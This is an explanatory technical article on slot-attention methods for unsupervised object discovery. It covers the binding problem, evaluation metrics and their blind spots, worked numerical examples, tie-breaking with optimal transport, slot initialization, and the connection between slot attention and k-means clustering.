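# Slot-based object discovery from raw pixels and where it fails

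## What is object discovery from pixels, and how is it scored?

Object discovery is the task of dividing an image or video into separate objects without training on labels or hand-drawn outlines. A program receives only pixels. For each image, it returns a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), each of which should describe one object, and a mask for each vector, which is the set of pixels the object covers. Researchers call these vectors slots. Object-centric learning is the wider effort to store each object in its own part of a model's state. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, the module that most current work builds on.

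Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, write the goal as a transformation $r$ that maps an image $x$ to $r(x) = \{z_1, \dots, z_K\}$, where each $z_k$ corresponds to one object. The curly brackets denote a set, since the objects in a scene have no natural order. A method that puts the cube in slot 2 on one run and in slot 5 on the next has therefore made no mistake.

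There is no agreed definition of "object". Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that a tree, a hole or a river is obvious to people but hard to define formally, and that what counts as one object depends on the context and the task. In practice, the dataset determines what counts as an object. For computer-rendered scenes, the graphics program records which pixels belong to which object; for photographs, human annotators draw the outlines. Researchers use these true masks only to score a model, not to train it.

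People want slots because a model might be able to recombine separate descriptions of objects to represent scenes it has not encountered, and because these descriptions might be a better basis than pixels for reasoning and planning. These benefits still need testing. Dittadi and colleagues present several of them as hypotheses, and Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report "a consistent lack of empirical evidence" that object-centric methods learn from fewer examples or help to identify causal mechanisms.

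### The binding problem

Suppose one vector describes a whole scene, with one number each for redness, greenness, apple shape and pear shape. A red apple switches on two of the four. If there is also a green pear, all four are on, but a green apple beside a red pear would produce the same pattern. Greff and colleagues use this example to illustrate the superposition catastrophe. The general version is called the binding problem. A description of several objects has to record which features go together as well as which are present.

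The most direct fix is to give each object its own vector, called a slot. With red and apple in one slot and green and pear in another, it is clear which color belongs to which fruit. If each slot is tied to a fixed location, an object that moves may have to change slots, and if each is tied to a category, two objects of the same category cannot both have one. Greff and colleagues therefore describe a more general kind, instance slots, which all share one format and can each hold any object. Identical slots will all end up with the same content unless something breaks the tie between them.

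Psychologists had a similar idea decades earlier, called the object file. *The Control of Event-File Management* credits the concept to Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, and *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object* defines it as a temporary episodic representation containing information about an object's features. In the classic experiment, two frames each show a letter, the letters vanish, the frames move, and a single letter appears in one of them. People name that letter faster if it appeared earlier in the same frame, as if the frame had carried its contents along. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, Anne Treisman said, "If the object moves or changes, the object file is updated". Locatello and colleagues liken their slots to object files because all slots share a common format and each can store any object in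 the input.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information an ordinary vision network keeps. They made images containing 18 objects each, drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes, and passed them to DINOv2-Large. This is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes one vector for each patch plus one summary vector for the whole image. They then trained small networks, called probes, to read off which of the 64 possible colour–shape pairs each image contained. Their measure is

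$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $O$ lists the pairs that are present, $Z$ is the representation, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Before anyone looks at the representation, the uncertainty is 39.9 bits. The summary vector resolved 19.4 of them, or 48.5%. All the patch vectors together resolved 36.8, or 92.2%. Single features survived in the summary vector much better than pairs did: the best probe removed 91% of the baseline errors on which colours and shapes were present, and only 64% of the errors on which pairs were. (All these figures are lower bounds in principle, since a better probe could only find more.)

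The 92% result challenges the view that binding requires slots. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) adds that a probe can reliably decode whether two patches belong to the same object, especially from DINOv2, and suggests that explicit modules such as slot attention may be unnecessary for fixing binding failures. However, a grid of patch vectors is not a set of objects, even though it may contain the information about which patches belong together. That information still has to be extracted, and these experiments extracted it with probes trained on labels. Huang and colleagues also caution that a probe shows what information a representation contains, not whether the network uses it.

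### Encoders, decoders and the models before slot attention

Most methods in this family are autoencoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into features: a grid of colour values goes in, and a grid of vectors comes out, each summarising what lies at and around one location. A further step condenses the features into $K$ slots. A decoder is a network that runs the other way, from slots back to an image. An autoencoder is the two joined together, with training that adjusts both until the output resembles the input. No labels are necessary, because the image itself is the right answer. The usual measure of the mismatch, the reconstruction error, is the mean squared difference

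$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image and $D$ is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels.

Copying an image would be trivial if all of it could pass straight through. The slots prevent that, because a handful of short vectors holds far less than an image does. Researchers also restrict the decoder. In the one that Locatello and colleagues used, each slot separately produces a full-size picture $\hat{x}_k$ and a map $m_k$ of mask values. At every pixel a softmax (a function that makes numbers positive and sum to one) rescales the $K$ mask values, and the final image is the weighted sum

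$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \odot \hat{x}_k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The masks come free with the reconstruction: each pixel goes to the slot with the largest weight there.

Many failures of these methods arise because the reconstruction error measures how well the image is rebuilt, not whether each slot holds one object. Slots end up with one object each when dividing the image this way makes it easy to reconstruct, which depends on the images, the size of the slots and the decoder.

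This approach developed over several models. AIR (Attend, Infer, Repeat), from 2016, cuts a small window, or glimpse, around one object at a time and encodes it, so the number of slots can vary from image to image. MONet, from 2019, also works in sequence but uses masks instead of windows. One network assigns part of the image to a mask, then part of what remains to the next, and a second network encodes and redraws each masked part. IODINE, also from 2019, treats all slots at once. It initializes every slot, decodes them, compares the result with the image, adjusts the slots, and repeats. Locatello and colleagues replaced these repeated rounds of decoding and encoding with a single encoding step, and matched or beat both 2019 models on the simple scenes used at the time.

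### The datasets

Six datasets recur throughout this literature. The first four rows of the table are computer-generated, and the last two are real footage.

| Dataset | Contents | Objects per scene |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 3D cubes, spheres and cylinders in 8 colours, 2 sizes and 2 materials (rubber, metal) on a plain grey backdrop | 3–10 |
| Multi-dSprites | Flat ellipses, squares and hearts in random colours on uniform grey, sometimes overlapping | 2–5 |
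| MOVi-C | Realistic 3D-scanned objects in motion against detailed backgrounds | 3–10 |
| MOVi-E | The same kind of scene with more objects and a moving camera | 11–23 |
| COCO | Photographs of everyday scenes | varies |
| YouTube-VIS | Videos from YouTube | varies |

Many papers use CLEVR6, the 53,483 of CLEVR's 100,000 images that contain at most six objects. The MOVi datasets draw on around 1,000 scanned objects, according to Rubinstein and colleagues. Recent video papers typically use MOVi-C and MOVi-E together with YouTube-VIS, as *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) does. In photographs, anything the annotators did not outline counts as background, even if it looks like an object.

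The scores in this table vary widely. Most papers report the foreground adjusted Rand index. On CLEVR6, Locatello and colleagues reached 98.8% with slot attention, level with IODINE and just above MONet's 96.2%. On COCO, *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports 21.4% for slot attention and 38.7% for its own, much later method.

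### Foreground adjusted Rand index

The slots have no order, so a score cannot ask whether slot 3 found the cube. The Rand index gets round this by asking about pairs of pixels. Take any two pixels: do the true masks put them in the same object, and do the predicted masks put them in the same slot? The index is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree. Even a random grouping would agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and rescales. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels that object $i$ and slot $j$ share, $a_i$ the number in object $i$, $b_j$ the number in slot $j$, and $n$ the total. With $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$ for the number of pairs among $m$ pixels,

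$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

Perfect agreement gives an ARI of 1, and random grouping gives 0 on average. The foreground version, FG-ARI, uses the same formula but excludes pixels labeled as background in the true masks.

Suppose two objects have 4 pixels each, and one slot covers the first object while two slots cover 2 pixels each of the second. The 8 pixels form 28 pairs. The objects contain $6+6=12$ of these pairs, the slots contain $6+1+1=8$, and the overlaps also contain 8. Chance agreement is $E = 12\times 8/28 \approx 3.43$, and the score is $(8-3.43)/(10-3.43) \approx 0.70$. If a single slot covers both objects instead, it contains all 28 pairs, the overlaps contain 12, $E$ is also 12, and the score is 0.

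So in this small case, splitting an object (over-segmentation) lowers the score much less than merging objects (under-segmentation), but the reverse can also happen. With three objects of 36, 36 and 4 pixels, merging the small one into a large one still scores about 0.90, while cutting a large one into equal halves scores about 0.76. *Motion-Refined DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) notes that FG-ARI can favour either error, and unequal object sizes are one reason. The number of pixel pairs in an object grows with the square of its area, so large objects dominate the total. For this reason, *xMOD* (2025) reports F1@50 alongside ARI. F1@50 counts objects instead of pixels, and an object counts as found only if some predicted mask overlaps it by at least half.

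### Scores based on overlap

The other two common scores start from intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number that either covers. Write $G_1,\dots,G_M$ for the true masks and $P_1,\dots,P_K$ for the predicted ones. Mean best overlap (mBO) gives each true object whichever predicted mask fits it best:

$$\mathrm{mBO} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j \frac{|G_i\cap P_j|}{|G_i\cup P_j|}.$$

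Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is stricter. It allows each predicted mask to serve only one true mask, and picks the one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ with the largest total overlap:

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|G_i\cap P_{\sigma(i)}|}{|G_i\cup P_{\sigma(i)}|}.$$

A true mask with no matching predicted mask scores 0. *CLEVRTEX* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021), a benchmark that adds textures to CLEVR-like scenes, counts the background as a true mask in the average score.

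The table gives all four scores for five possible outcomes on an image with the two 4-pixel objects and 8 pixels of background. Here mIoU includes the background, and "ARI" is computed over the whole image.

| Outcome | FG-ARI | ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object and the background in its own slot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One object split over two slots | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
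| Both objects in one slot, background in another | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each slot holds one object and half the background | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Everything in one slot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The fourth row is the most important. Each mask is twice as large as its object, but FG-ARI is still perfect because the extra area covers only background pixels, which FG-ARI excludes. mBO drops to 0.50. But mBO also has a weakness, shown in the third row. One mask can be the best match for two objects, so a model that fails to separate them still scores 0.50. Whole-image ARI gives the same failure 0.73 because it depends heavily on the background.

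If an image has only one labelled object, splitting that object between slots in any way makes FG-ARI exactly 0. Covering it with a single slot makes the formula 0/0, which software conventionally reports as 1. A model that puts the entire image into one slot therefore scores 1 on such images.

### Do the blind spots matter in practice?

The choice of metric changes which model ranks first. Karazija and colleagues scored ten models on plain CLEVR. Slot attention had the highest FG-ARI, 95.9%, but its mIoU was only 36.6%, with a standard deviation of 25 points over three training runs. A modified version of SPAIR, a descendant of AIR, had the best mIoU, 66.0%, and an FG-ARI of 77.1%. Karazija and colleagues explain that models that assign every pixel freely tend to give nearby bits of background to an object, whereas a glimpse keeps each object inside a compact window (the fourth row of the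 table above). Dittadi and colleagues trained four object-centric models on five synthetic datasets, with ten random seeds each, and also found that the ranking changed substantially with the metric.

Scores can move in opposite directions within one method. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026) compared two masking strategies for training on COCO. By the end of training, the attention-guided strategy scored 12.7 points higher on whole-image ARI but 2.6 points lower on FG-ARI. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) reports a larger divergence on MOVi-C. Adding a training term that rewards consistency over time, without a second term to restrain it, raised ARI from 49.2 to 74.4 but lowered FG-ARI from 62.3 to 43.9 and mBO from 22.1 to 19.2. Judged by ARI alone, the change would look like a large improvement. The paper advises reporting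 all four scores and giving more weight to mBO and mIoU, which seems sensible for still images if readers remember that mBO tolerates merged objects.

FG-ARI can also miss a difference between models. In Rubinstein and colleagues' comparison on MOVi-E, two slot-based models, DINOSAUR and FT-DINOSAUR, both score 71.1 on FG-ARI, but DINOSAUR scores 24.2 on mBO and FT-DINOSAUR scores 29.9. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model trained on a very large collection of masks, scores 84.7 on FG-ARI and 69.7 on mBO, so most of its advantage is in the mask boundaries. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that such models largely solve the problem of dividing a scene into objects. That is a fair conclusion for someone who only needs masks, but it leaves open whether a system can find objects without masks to learn from, which is the task here.

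In video, a slot should also stay with the same object across frames. Researchers usually compute FG-ARI over a whole clip, treating it as one large image, so the score drops when slots swap objects. For example, if two 4-pixel objects are segmented perfectly in each of two frames but their slots swap between the frames, the score is about −0.07. Scoring each frame separately and averaging would give 1. Video FG-ARI and image FG-ARI are therefore not comparable, even on the same footage.

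All of these scores measure mask quality, but the task also requires vectors. A slot could have a perfect mask and still hold little usable information about its object. To check this, Dittadi and colleagues froze the trained models and taught small networks to predict each object's colour, shape, size and position from its slot. Models with a higher ARI generally did better on this test too, so on simple scenes the mask scores are a reasonable guide to what the slots contain. However, all five datasets were synthetic, with object properties that vary independently of each other, which is rarely true of real objects.

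## How does slot attention turn an image into slots?

Slot attention sits between the encoder and the decoder. It takes $N$ feature vectors, one for each location in the image, and outputs $K$ slots, where the user chooses $K$. For CLEVR, Locatello and colleagues used a small four-layer encoder that kept the full 128 × 128 resolution, so the module condensed 16,384 features into 7 slots of 64 numbers each. Every slot starts as random noise. Over three rounds, the module compares each slot with each feature, divides the features among the slots, and moves each slot towards the features it received.

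The module ignores the order of the features, so the encoder adds position information to each one, computed from its distances to the four edges of the image. Without this information, the model was much worse at finding objects.

### One round, step by step

The model draws its $K$ starting slots independently from one Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, whose mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ it learns in training. Because no slot has parameters of its own, a user can change $K$ after training, for example from 7 to 11 for more crowded scenes.

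Each round begins with three learned linear maps. The map $q$ turns each slot $s_j$ into a query, $k$ turns each feature $x_i$ into a key, and $v$ turns each feature into a value, all of length $D$. Queries and keys determine how well a slot and a feature match, and the value is what the slot receives. The match is a scaled dot product, and a softmax over the slots turns the matches into weights:

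$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j).$$

Each feature's weights add up to one across the slots, so more weight on one slot means less on the others. This is why slots are said to compete. In the attention layers of an ordinary transformer, the softmax runs over the inputs instead. If slot attention did the same, each slot's weights would be independent of the other slots, and three slots could describe the same cube while a sphere was missed. When Locatello and colleagues made that change, performance dropped significantly.

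The next step gives each slot the weighted mean of the values:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the updates for large and small objects on the same scale. A plain weighted sum made training less stable and lowered the scores.

Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network with a memory, combines the old slot with $u_j$. In simplified form, it computes a candidate $\hat{s}_j$ and moves the slot part of the way towards it, $s_j \leftarrow (1-z)\odot s_j + z\odot \hat{s}_j$, where the gate $z$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A small feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then adds a correction. All slots share the same GRU and MLP. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to zero mean and unit variance, keeps features and slots in a similar range.

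After the first round, a slot often still covers parts of several objects. By the second round, most slots cover a single object. Training with one round gave clearly worse results than training with three, while more than three slowed learning. At test time, extra rounds generally helped, especially in crowded scenes.

The module also has a symmetry that matters for everything below. Let $\pi_x$ reorder the features and $\pi_s$ reorder the starting slots. Then

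$$\mathrm{SlotAttention}(\pi_x x,\ \pi_s s) = \pi_s\,\mathrm{SlotAttention}(x, s).$$

Shuffling the features does not change the output slots, and shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output slots in the same way. This is because each step either processes every slot or feature separately with the same parameters, or sums over all of them, and a sum does not depend on order. As a result, only the slots' random starting values determine which slot ends up with which object.

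### A worked example

This example leaves out the learned parts to show the competition on its own. Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ leave their inputs unchanged, and the weighted mean replaces the old slot, with no GRU or MLP. The image has four patches. The two from a red object each have features (2, 0), and the two from a blue object each have features (0, 2). The two slots start at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

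The dot product of a red feature with slot 1 is 2, and with slot 2 it is 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}=\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41 and 0.71, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The blue features have the same weights the other way round. Slot 1 therefore moves to

$$\frac{2\times 0.67\,(2,0) + 2\times 0.33\,(0,2)}{2\times 0.67 + 2\times 0.33} = (1.34,\ 0.66).$$

| After round | Weight of a red feature on slot 1 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
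|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.50, 1.00) |
| 1 | 0.67 | (1.34, 0.66) | (0.66, 1.34) |
| 2 | 0.72 | (1.45, 0.55) | (0.55, 1.45) |
| 3 | 0.78 | (1.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 1.56) |
| Many | 0.91 | (1.82, 0.18) | (0.18, 1.82) |

The slots move apart, and slot 1's small initial bias towards red becomes a strong one. But the division never becomes complete, and even after many rounds slot 1 takes 9% of each blue feature.

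The outcome also depends on how long the feature vectors are. If they were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same starting slots would go to (0.59, 0.41) and (0.41, 0.59), then to (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and end up identical. For features of length $a$, slot 1 has the form $(aw,\ a(1-w))$, slot 2 is its mirror image, and $m = 2w-1$ measures how far apart they are. One round changes $m$ to $\tanh\!\big(a^2 m / (2\sqrt{2})\big)$, so slots that start close together separate only if $a$ is greater than about 1.68. In the full model, layer normalisation and the learned maps $q$ and $k$ set this scale.

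The example also shows why the direction of the softmax matters. If both slots start nearer to red, at (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4), the first round with the softmax over slots moves them to (1.08, 0.92) and (0.93, 1.07). Later rounds bring them to the same final positions as in the table, one for each colour. With the softmax over features, both slots end at (1.82, 0.18), and neither describes the blue object.

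### From slots back to pixels

The training signal for the maps $q$, $k$ and $v$ comes from the decoder. Locatello and colleagues used a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies one slot into every cell of a grid (8 × 8 for CLEVR), adds position information to each cell, and passes the grid through convolutional layers that enlarge it to the size of the image. The decoder uses the same weights for every slot and outputs a picture and mask values for each. These masks, called alpha masks, blend the pictures into the final image.

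Training passes the squared reconstruction error back through the decoder, the three rounds of attention and the encoder, adjusting all of them together. The error measures only how closely the output matches the image, so it does not require the slots to correspond to objects. Locatello and colleagues write in their appendix that slot attention "does not know about objects per-se". Dividing the image by colour or into blocks of neighbouring pixels is an equally valid solution.

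Such a model produces two sets of masks, the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from the last round and the decoder's alpha masks, and papers differ in which set they score. The two can look quite different because the encoder can gather information about a whole object at one location. A slot may then attend to a small spot on a sphere and still decode into the full sphere. The 2020 object-discovery scores use the alpha masks.

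### The 2020 experiments

Locatello and colleagues trained on three simple datasets called CLEVR6, Multi-dSprites, and Tetrominoes. Each Tetrominoes image is tiny and contains three Tetris-like block shapes. The scores are FG-ARI in percent, averaged over five training runs. "Slot MLP" is a control in which an ordinary network produces all the slots at once, in a fixed order.

| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
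|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 (four of five runs) |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Slot MLP | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The control shows that several vectors and a slot-by-slot decoder are not enough on these datasets, and that how features reach the slots matters a great deal. On eight GPUs, slot attention took about 24 hours to train on CLEVR6, while IODINE, the most similar method, took about seven days.

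Objects in these datasets mostly have a single colour, so a model could do well by grouping pixels by colour. To test this, Locatello and colleagues removed colour from two datasets. On a greyscale version of CLEVR6, FG-ARI was still 98.5%, but greyscale images keep differences in brightness and shading. On a binarised version of Multi-dSprites, with white shapes on black, only shape remains, and the score was 69.4%. This was similar to earlier models (68.5% for R-NEM and 64.8% for IODINE) but more than 20 points below slot attention's score on the coloured version. Colour was clearly helping, although the comparison is a little loose because the binarised runs used four slots instead of six.

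The Tetrominoes run that Locatello and colleagues left out of their average had divided the image into stripes instead of objects. They point out that its reconstruction error on the training images was much higher, so a user could spot such a failure without labels. But this check is not reliable, because *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes runs that reconstructed the image well while dividing it into regions unrelated to its content. Runs can also differ in milder ways. *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) shows two runs of the same model with different random seeds. One separates objects cleanly while the other mixes them with the background, and FG-ARI does not reflect this difference.

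Most of the 2020 models spread the background across all slots. When Locatello and colleagues trained five CLEVR6 models with 11 slots, only one learned to put the background in its own slot. They also expected the method's main weakness, difficulty with more complicated backgrounds and textures, because it has the same decoder and reconstruction loss as IODINE. Later benchmarks confirmed this weakness.

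### When two slots are the same

If both slots in the worked example start at (1, 0.5), every feature splits 0.5 and 0.5 between them. Both slots then move to (1, 1), the mean of all four features, and stay there in every later round.

The full model has the same problem because it is symmetric, meaning that swapping two starting slots swaps their outputs. If the two starting slots are equal, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so the outputs must also stay unchanged. The two outputs must therefore be equal, however $q$, $k$, $v$ and the GRU are trained.

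Random starting slots have zero probability of being exactly tied, but nearly tied slots are also a problem because they separate slowly. If the slots in the example start at (1.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01), their gap grows by a factor of about 1.4 per round, and after three rounds they have reached only about (1.03, 0.97) and (0.97, 1.03). Slots can also become alike later, as they did with the shorter feature vectors. Zhang and colleagues cite a video experiment with two objects and five slots, in which the three spare slots became nearly identical. If several new objects then enter the scene, those three slots can together follow only one of them. More noise at the start does not solve this, because slots can still converge afterwards and a very noisy start makes the model unreliable.

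Zhang and colleagues based their remedy on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. The features are the sources, the slots are the destinations, and the cost is high when a feature and a slot do not match. A standard fast method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix until both have the required sums. Slot attention rescales once over the slots (the softmax) and once over the features (the weighted mean), which makes it a single Sinkhorn step.

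More Sinkhorn steps alone do not break ties, because the algorithm solves a version of the problem that favours spread-out assignments and so divides a feature equally between equal slots. Exact transport solvers do break ties, but they are slow, and their gradients are piecewise constant, so a network cannot learn the costs through them. MESH (Minimize Entropy of Sinkhorn) is a compromise that works as follows:

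1. Compute the cost of every slot–feature pair, and add a tiny amount of random noise.
2. Run Sinkhorn to get an assignment $P$, and compute its entropy $H(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$, which is low when each entry is close to 0 or 1.
3. Change the costs slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, with a step of fixed length.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times (more than four brought little benefit), then run Sinkhorn on the adjusted costs and use the result as the attention weights.

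With two equal slots, a 50–50 split has the highest entropy, so any uneven split lowers it, and the noise determines which slot gets the larger share. The fixed step length amplifies the noise when slots are nearly equal but otherwise leaves it negligible. With MESH, all slots can even start from the same vector.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary slot attention, a version with the full Sinkhorn algorithm but no tie-breaking, and MESH. The last three rows come from CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos of moving and colliding objects. The model saw the first and 128th frames. In 68.8% of the videos, the number of objects rose by at least two between those frames. "Consistency" is the share of objects that the same slot captured correctly in both frames.

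| Dataset | Score (%) | Slot attention | Full Sinkhorn | MESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-dSprites | FG-ARI | 92.2 | 87.2 | 95.6 |
| Multi-dSprites | Foreground mIoU | 24.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| CLEVRTEX | FG-ARI | 52.8 | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| CLEVRER | FG-ARI | 69.6 | 82.9 | 92.9 |
| CLEVRER | Foreground mIoU | 12.2 | 7.0 | 54.4 |
| CLEVRER | Consistency | 12.8 | 26.8 | 55.4 |

On still images, much of the improvement comes from the additional Sinkhorn steps rather than from tie-breaking, and on Multi-dSprites these steps account for nearly all of the gain in mIoU. The Sinkhorn versions also learn how much weight to give each feature and slot, which may help them discount the background. On the videos, where new objects need spare slots, tie-breaking makes the larger difference, as the theory would suggest. In a related test on CLEVR, training took slightly longer with MESH (2.4 hours) than without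 it (2.2 hours). Zhang and colleagues did not test on real photographs or footage, and they leave open whether such sparse attention helps there.

### Starting slots that fit the image

Randomly initialized slots contain no information about the particular image, so the first round divides the features based on the slots' arbitrary directions. Later rounds then have to correct this division. Several groups have tried to improve on random initialization since 2025.

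*Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct attempt with SmoothSA, which adds a small network called a "preheater". The preheater takes the random slots and the image features and predicts the slots that the last round will produce. It is trained to match the model's own final slots, so it needs no labels. Slot attention then starts from the prediction instead of from noise.

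Zhao and colleagues compared the model with a similar one that has no preheater, using DINOv2 features for both. On COCO, the preheater raised mBO from 31.1 to 33.2 and whole-image ARI from 22.0 to 26.2, while FG-ARI barely changed (41.4 and 42.1). On CLEVRTEX, mBO fell from 63.3 to 60.0. So the preheater helps somewhat on photographs, but not everywhere. They got clearer evidence about the starting slots by training models with three rounds and testing them with fewer. Cutting three rounds to one barely hurt performance with the preheater, but performance collapsed without it. This suggests that the later rounds mostly make up for uninformative starting slots.

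Other methods choose the starting slots from the image's features. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* first uses two slots to divide the image into foreground and background, and reports that random starting slots often separated the two poorly. It instead chooses the starting slots with K-Means++, which picks centres from among the features and favours ones far from those already picked. *MetaSlot* (2025) runs slot attention once from random slots, replaces the resulting slots with the nearest entries in a learned list of object descriptions, and runs further rounds from those entries.

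*Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation*, an earlier paper by Zhao, Kannala and colleagues (2025), addresses the related problem of surplus slots. When an image has fewer objects than slots, the spare slots take some of the features, and an object may be split between slots. Deleting the spare slots at the end does not fix this, because the remaining slots have already formed in competition with them. The paper's method, DIAS, merges near-duplicate slots before the last round and then runs that round with the slots that remain. It also trains the first round's attention map to resemble the last round's, which was better in about 90% of cases.

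Each change has a modest effect. On COCO, the complete method reached an FG-ARI of 42.7. The score fell to 42.0 without the fresh round after merging, to 41.5 with neither that round nor merging, and to 41.8 without training the first round. Both DIAS and SmoothSA still need someone to set the initial number of slots.

### Slot attention as clustering

The worked example resembles k-means, the standard method for dividing data points into $K$ clusters. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Soft k-means replaces the hard assignment with weights proportional to $e^{-\beta\|s_j-x_i\|^2}$, where $\beta$ sets how sharp the division is. Locatello and colleagues described slot attention as a generalised form of soft k-means, with slots as the centres.

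The difference between distances and dot products is smaller than it looks. Expanding the square gives

$$-\beta\|s_j-x_i\|^2 = 2\beta\, s_j\cdot x_i - \beta\|s_j\|^2 - \beta\|x_i\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every slot, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves a dot product minus a penalty on the slot's length. Slot attention has no such penalty, so a long slot gets a larger share of the attention from every feature that points in roughly the same direction. If all slots have the same length, the two rules give the same result.

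Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, argue that a different clustering model fits better, one in which the features are points on a sphere that come from $K$ groups, each scattered around its own direction (a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions). The standard fitting procedure, like slot attention, alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that each point belongs to each group, which corresponds to the softmax, and then re-estimates each group's direction and share of the points. Slot attention's weighted mean can supply the direction but loses the share, because a slot receives the same update from 20 identical features as from 2,000. Krimmel and colleagues prove that no function can recover the share from the mean in general. Dividing the weighted sum by the fixed number $N$ instead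 preserves the share, and they found that this improved segmentation when a model had to handle more objects or slots than in training. The 2020 experiments had found a weighted sum worse, but apparently without that division.

If slot attention is so close to a clustering method, how much do its learned parts contribute? Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, removed all of them. They treat slots as particles that move among fixed features, and their simplified version is the update from the worked example, with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

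$$s_j \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_i a_{ij}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, s_j\cdot x_i}}{\sum_l e^{\beta\, s_l\cdot x_i}}.$$

The test used Pascal VOC, a set of photographs that typically show one or a few prominent objects. Each model grouped 196 patches into six slots, using features from a frozen DINO network. Only the grouping step differed between models. The table gives mBO against the masks of individual objects, averaged over three runs.

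| Grouping method | mBO from assignments | mBO from decoder masks |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Simplified, no learned parts | 37.4 | 32.2 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 29.9 |
| K-means | 30.5 | 27.5 |
| Simplified, with a sum instead of a mean | 19.2 | 22.2 |

The simplified version scores within a point of the full module when judged by its assignments, and about three points lower when judged by its decoder masks. The full module also reconstructs the features slightly better. Joy and colleagues take this to mean that simple competition is enough to form the groups, and that the learned parts mainly improve what the slots contain.

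The bottom row shows what the weighted mean is for. With a sum, a slot that collects more features becomes longer, a longer slot has larger dot products, and so it collects even more. The other slots shrink to zero. A mean can never be longer than the longest feature, which stops the runaway growth. Joy and colleagues derived an energy that the version with sums reduces at each step, and in the limit of very sharp assignments it equals $-\tfrac12\sum_j\|\sum_{i \in j} x_i\|^2$, where the inner sum runs over the features in slot $j$. Splitting a group lowers this energy only if the dot products between the two halves add up to a negative number, so features that all point in broadly similar directions tend to stay together. (The collapsed version had the highest FG-ARI from assignments, 0.50 compared with 0.19 for slot attention, a reminder of how that score treats images with a single labelled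 object.)

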